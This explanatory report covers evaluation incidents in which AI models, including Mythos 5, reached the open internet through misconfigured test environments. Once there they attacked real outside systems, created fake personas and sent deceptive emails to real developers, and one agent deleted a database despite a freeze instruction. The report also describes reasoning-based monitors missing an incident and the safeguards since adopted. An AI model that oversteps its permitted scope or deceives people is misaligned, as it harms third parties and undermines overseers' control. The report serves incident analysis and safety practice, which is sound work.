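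For Mythos 5 the false description explains much less. Clearer evidence that the surroundings were real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw individual results from the run, without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic treats this as a sign of biased reasoning. But the earlier context presumably included the false statement about internet access, so this comparison alone cannot separate bias from the effect of the prompt.

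The internal research model stopped on its own, and in July Anthropic presented this as grounds for cautious optimism. The model continued attacking in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

A test by the UK's AI Security Institute also counts against blaming the description alone. The institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, so a mistaken connection cannot explain the unauthorised actions the model took. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that these included creating fake online personas and sending deceptive emails to real software developers.

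In The Indian Express' *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?*, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, says that his company made an error and that the models then made matters worse by acting in unexpected ways. Both parts of that explanation seem right. None of the four incidents could have caused harm without the open internet connection, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented them. The models' behaviour explains why internet access led to attacks on strangers.

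The false description could also have misled a monitor. Anthropic tested new programs that read a model's reasoning after a run and look for reckless behaviour. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the surroundings as simulated. But the company's new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably in its tests.

### What outsiders can check

Anthropic is the only source for most of the detail, including the number of runs, the wording of most prompts and the results of the reruns. The company has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so other researchers can examine that incident themselves.

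On 2 September the US congressman Greg Casar complained that Anthropic had released so little information. Casar (2026) objected in particular to the company's assurance that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the incidents, which nobody outside the company could test without the logs. Anthropic has since reported that, in its own tests, one product's classifiers would have blocked the three incidents disclosed in July, and a separate safeguard for autonomous work would have blocked two of them. Casar had also asked whether there were only three incidents, and a week later Anthropic disclosed a fourth. The independent evaluator METR has agreed to investigate all four for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff.

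Other companies' disclosures support the basic account of an open connection. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI described the same clash of names and a model that attacked the real website. Meta said it learned of its own case from Irregular. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told the affected companies in late July and that Google was the last to disclose.

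Irregular describes all of these as one underlying issue. That helps in finding the fault, since one faulty exercise can affect every customer that uses it, but it is a poor way to count the harm. Irregular has not given a total. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, computer scientist Alan Woodward objects that a shared cause does not make several attacks a single incident.

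Woodward also notes that Irregular gives three different reasons for the clash of names: a human oversight, the obscurity of the real site, and people continually registering new names. Irregular plans to recheck its fictional names before each run. Woodward thinks this directly addresses only the third reason, by catching names registered after Irregular chose them. A more thorough recheck could also catch an obscure site that the first search missed.

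Irregular says the instructions gave the addresses on its own network where the model would find the target, while Anthropic says the instructions never limited where the model could look. Both accounts can be true, because telling a model where its target is does not forbid it to go elsewhere.

### Descriptions, instructions and blocks

Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests while it added protections. A new classifier checks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation.

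Outside testers who use models with reduced safeguards must now commit to a set of practices. Their environments have no internet access by default, and they should verify this before every evaluation. They should have the model try to break out of the environment under close supervision. They should also confirm that the exercise can be solved, because a model given an impossible task tends to try other routes. The prompt should state which targets and actions are allowed, and a live monitor should end any run that goes beyond them.

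Under the practices, testers should also word a boundary as "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The difference matters when somebody has misconfigured the environment.

| Form of the boundary | If the connection is open by mistake | If the agent ignores the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Description: "You do not have internet access" | It is false, and makes real systems look simulated | Nothing stops the agent |
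| Instruction: "You should not access the internet" | It still tells the agent what to do | Nothing stops the agent |
| Enforced restriction: a blocked connection | The block is missing, so other protections have to work | The block stops the agent |

An instruction is better than a description because it still applies if the tester is wrong about the network. But Lemkin's freeze was also an instruction, and Replit's agent deleted the database anyway, so the new wording is useful mainly as a backup to the block.

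Some tests cannot use the block because the model needs internet access to make them realistic. For these, Anthropic says it will work with outside testers to find out whether they can reliably detect and halt a model that leaves its permitted scope. The boundary then depends on a written scope and on a monitor that can distinguish an attack on a third party from the many permitted attacks.
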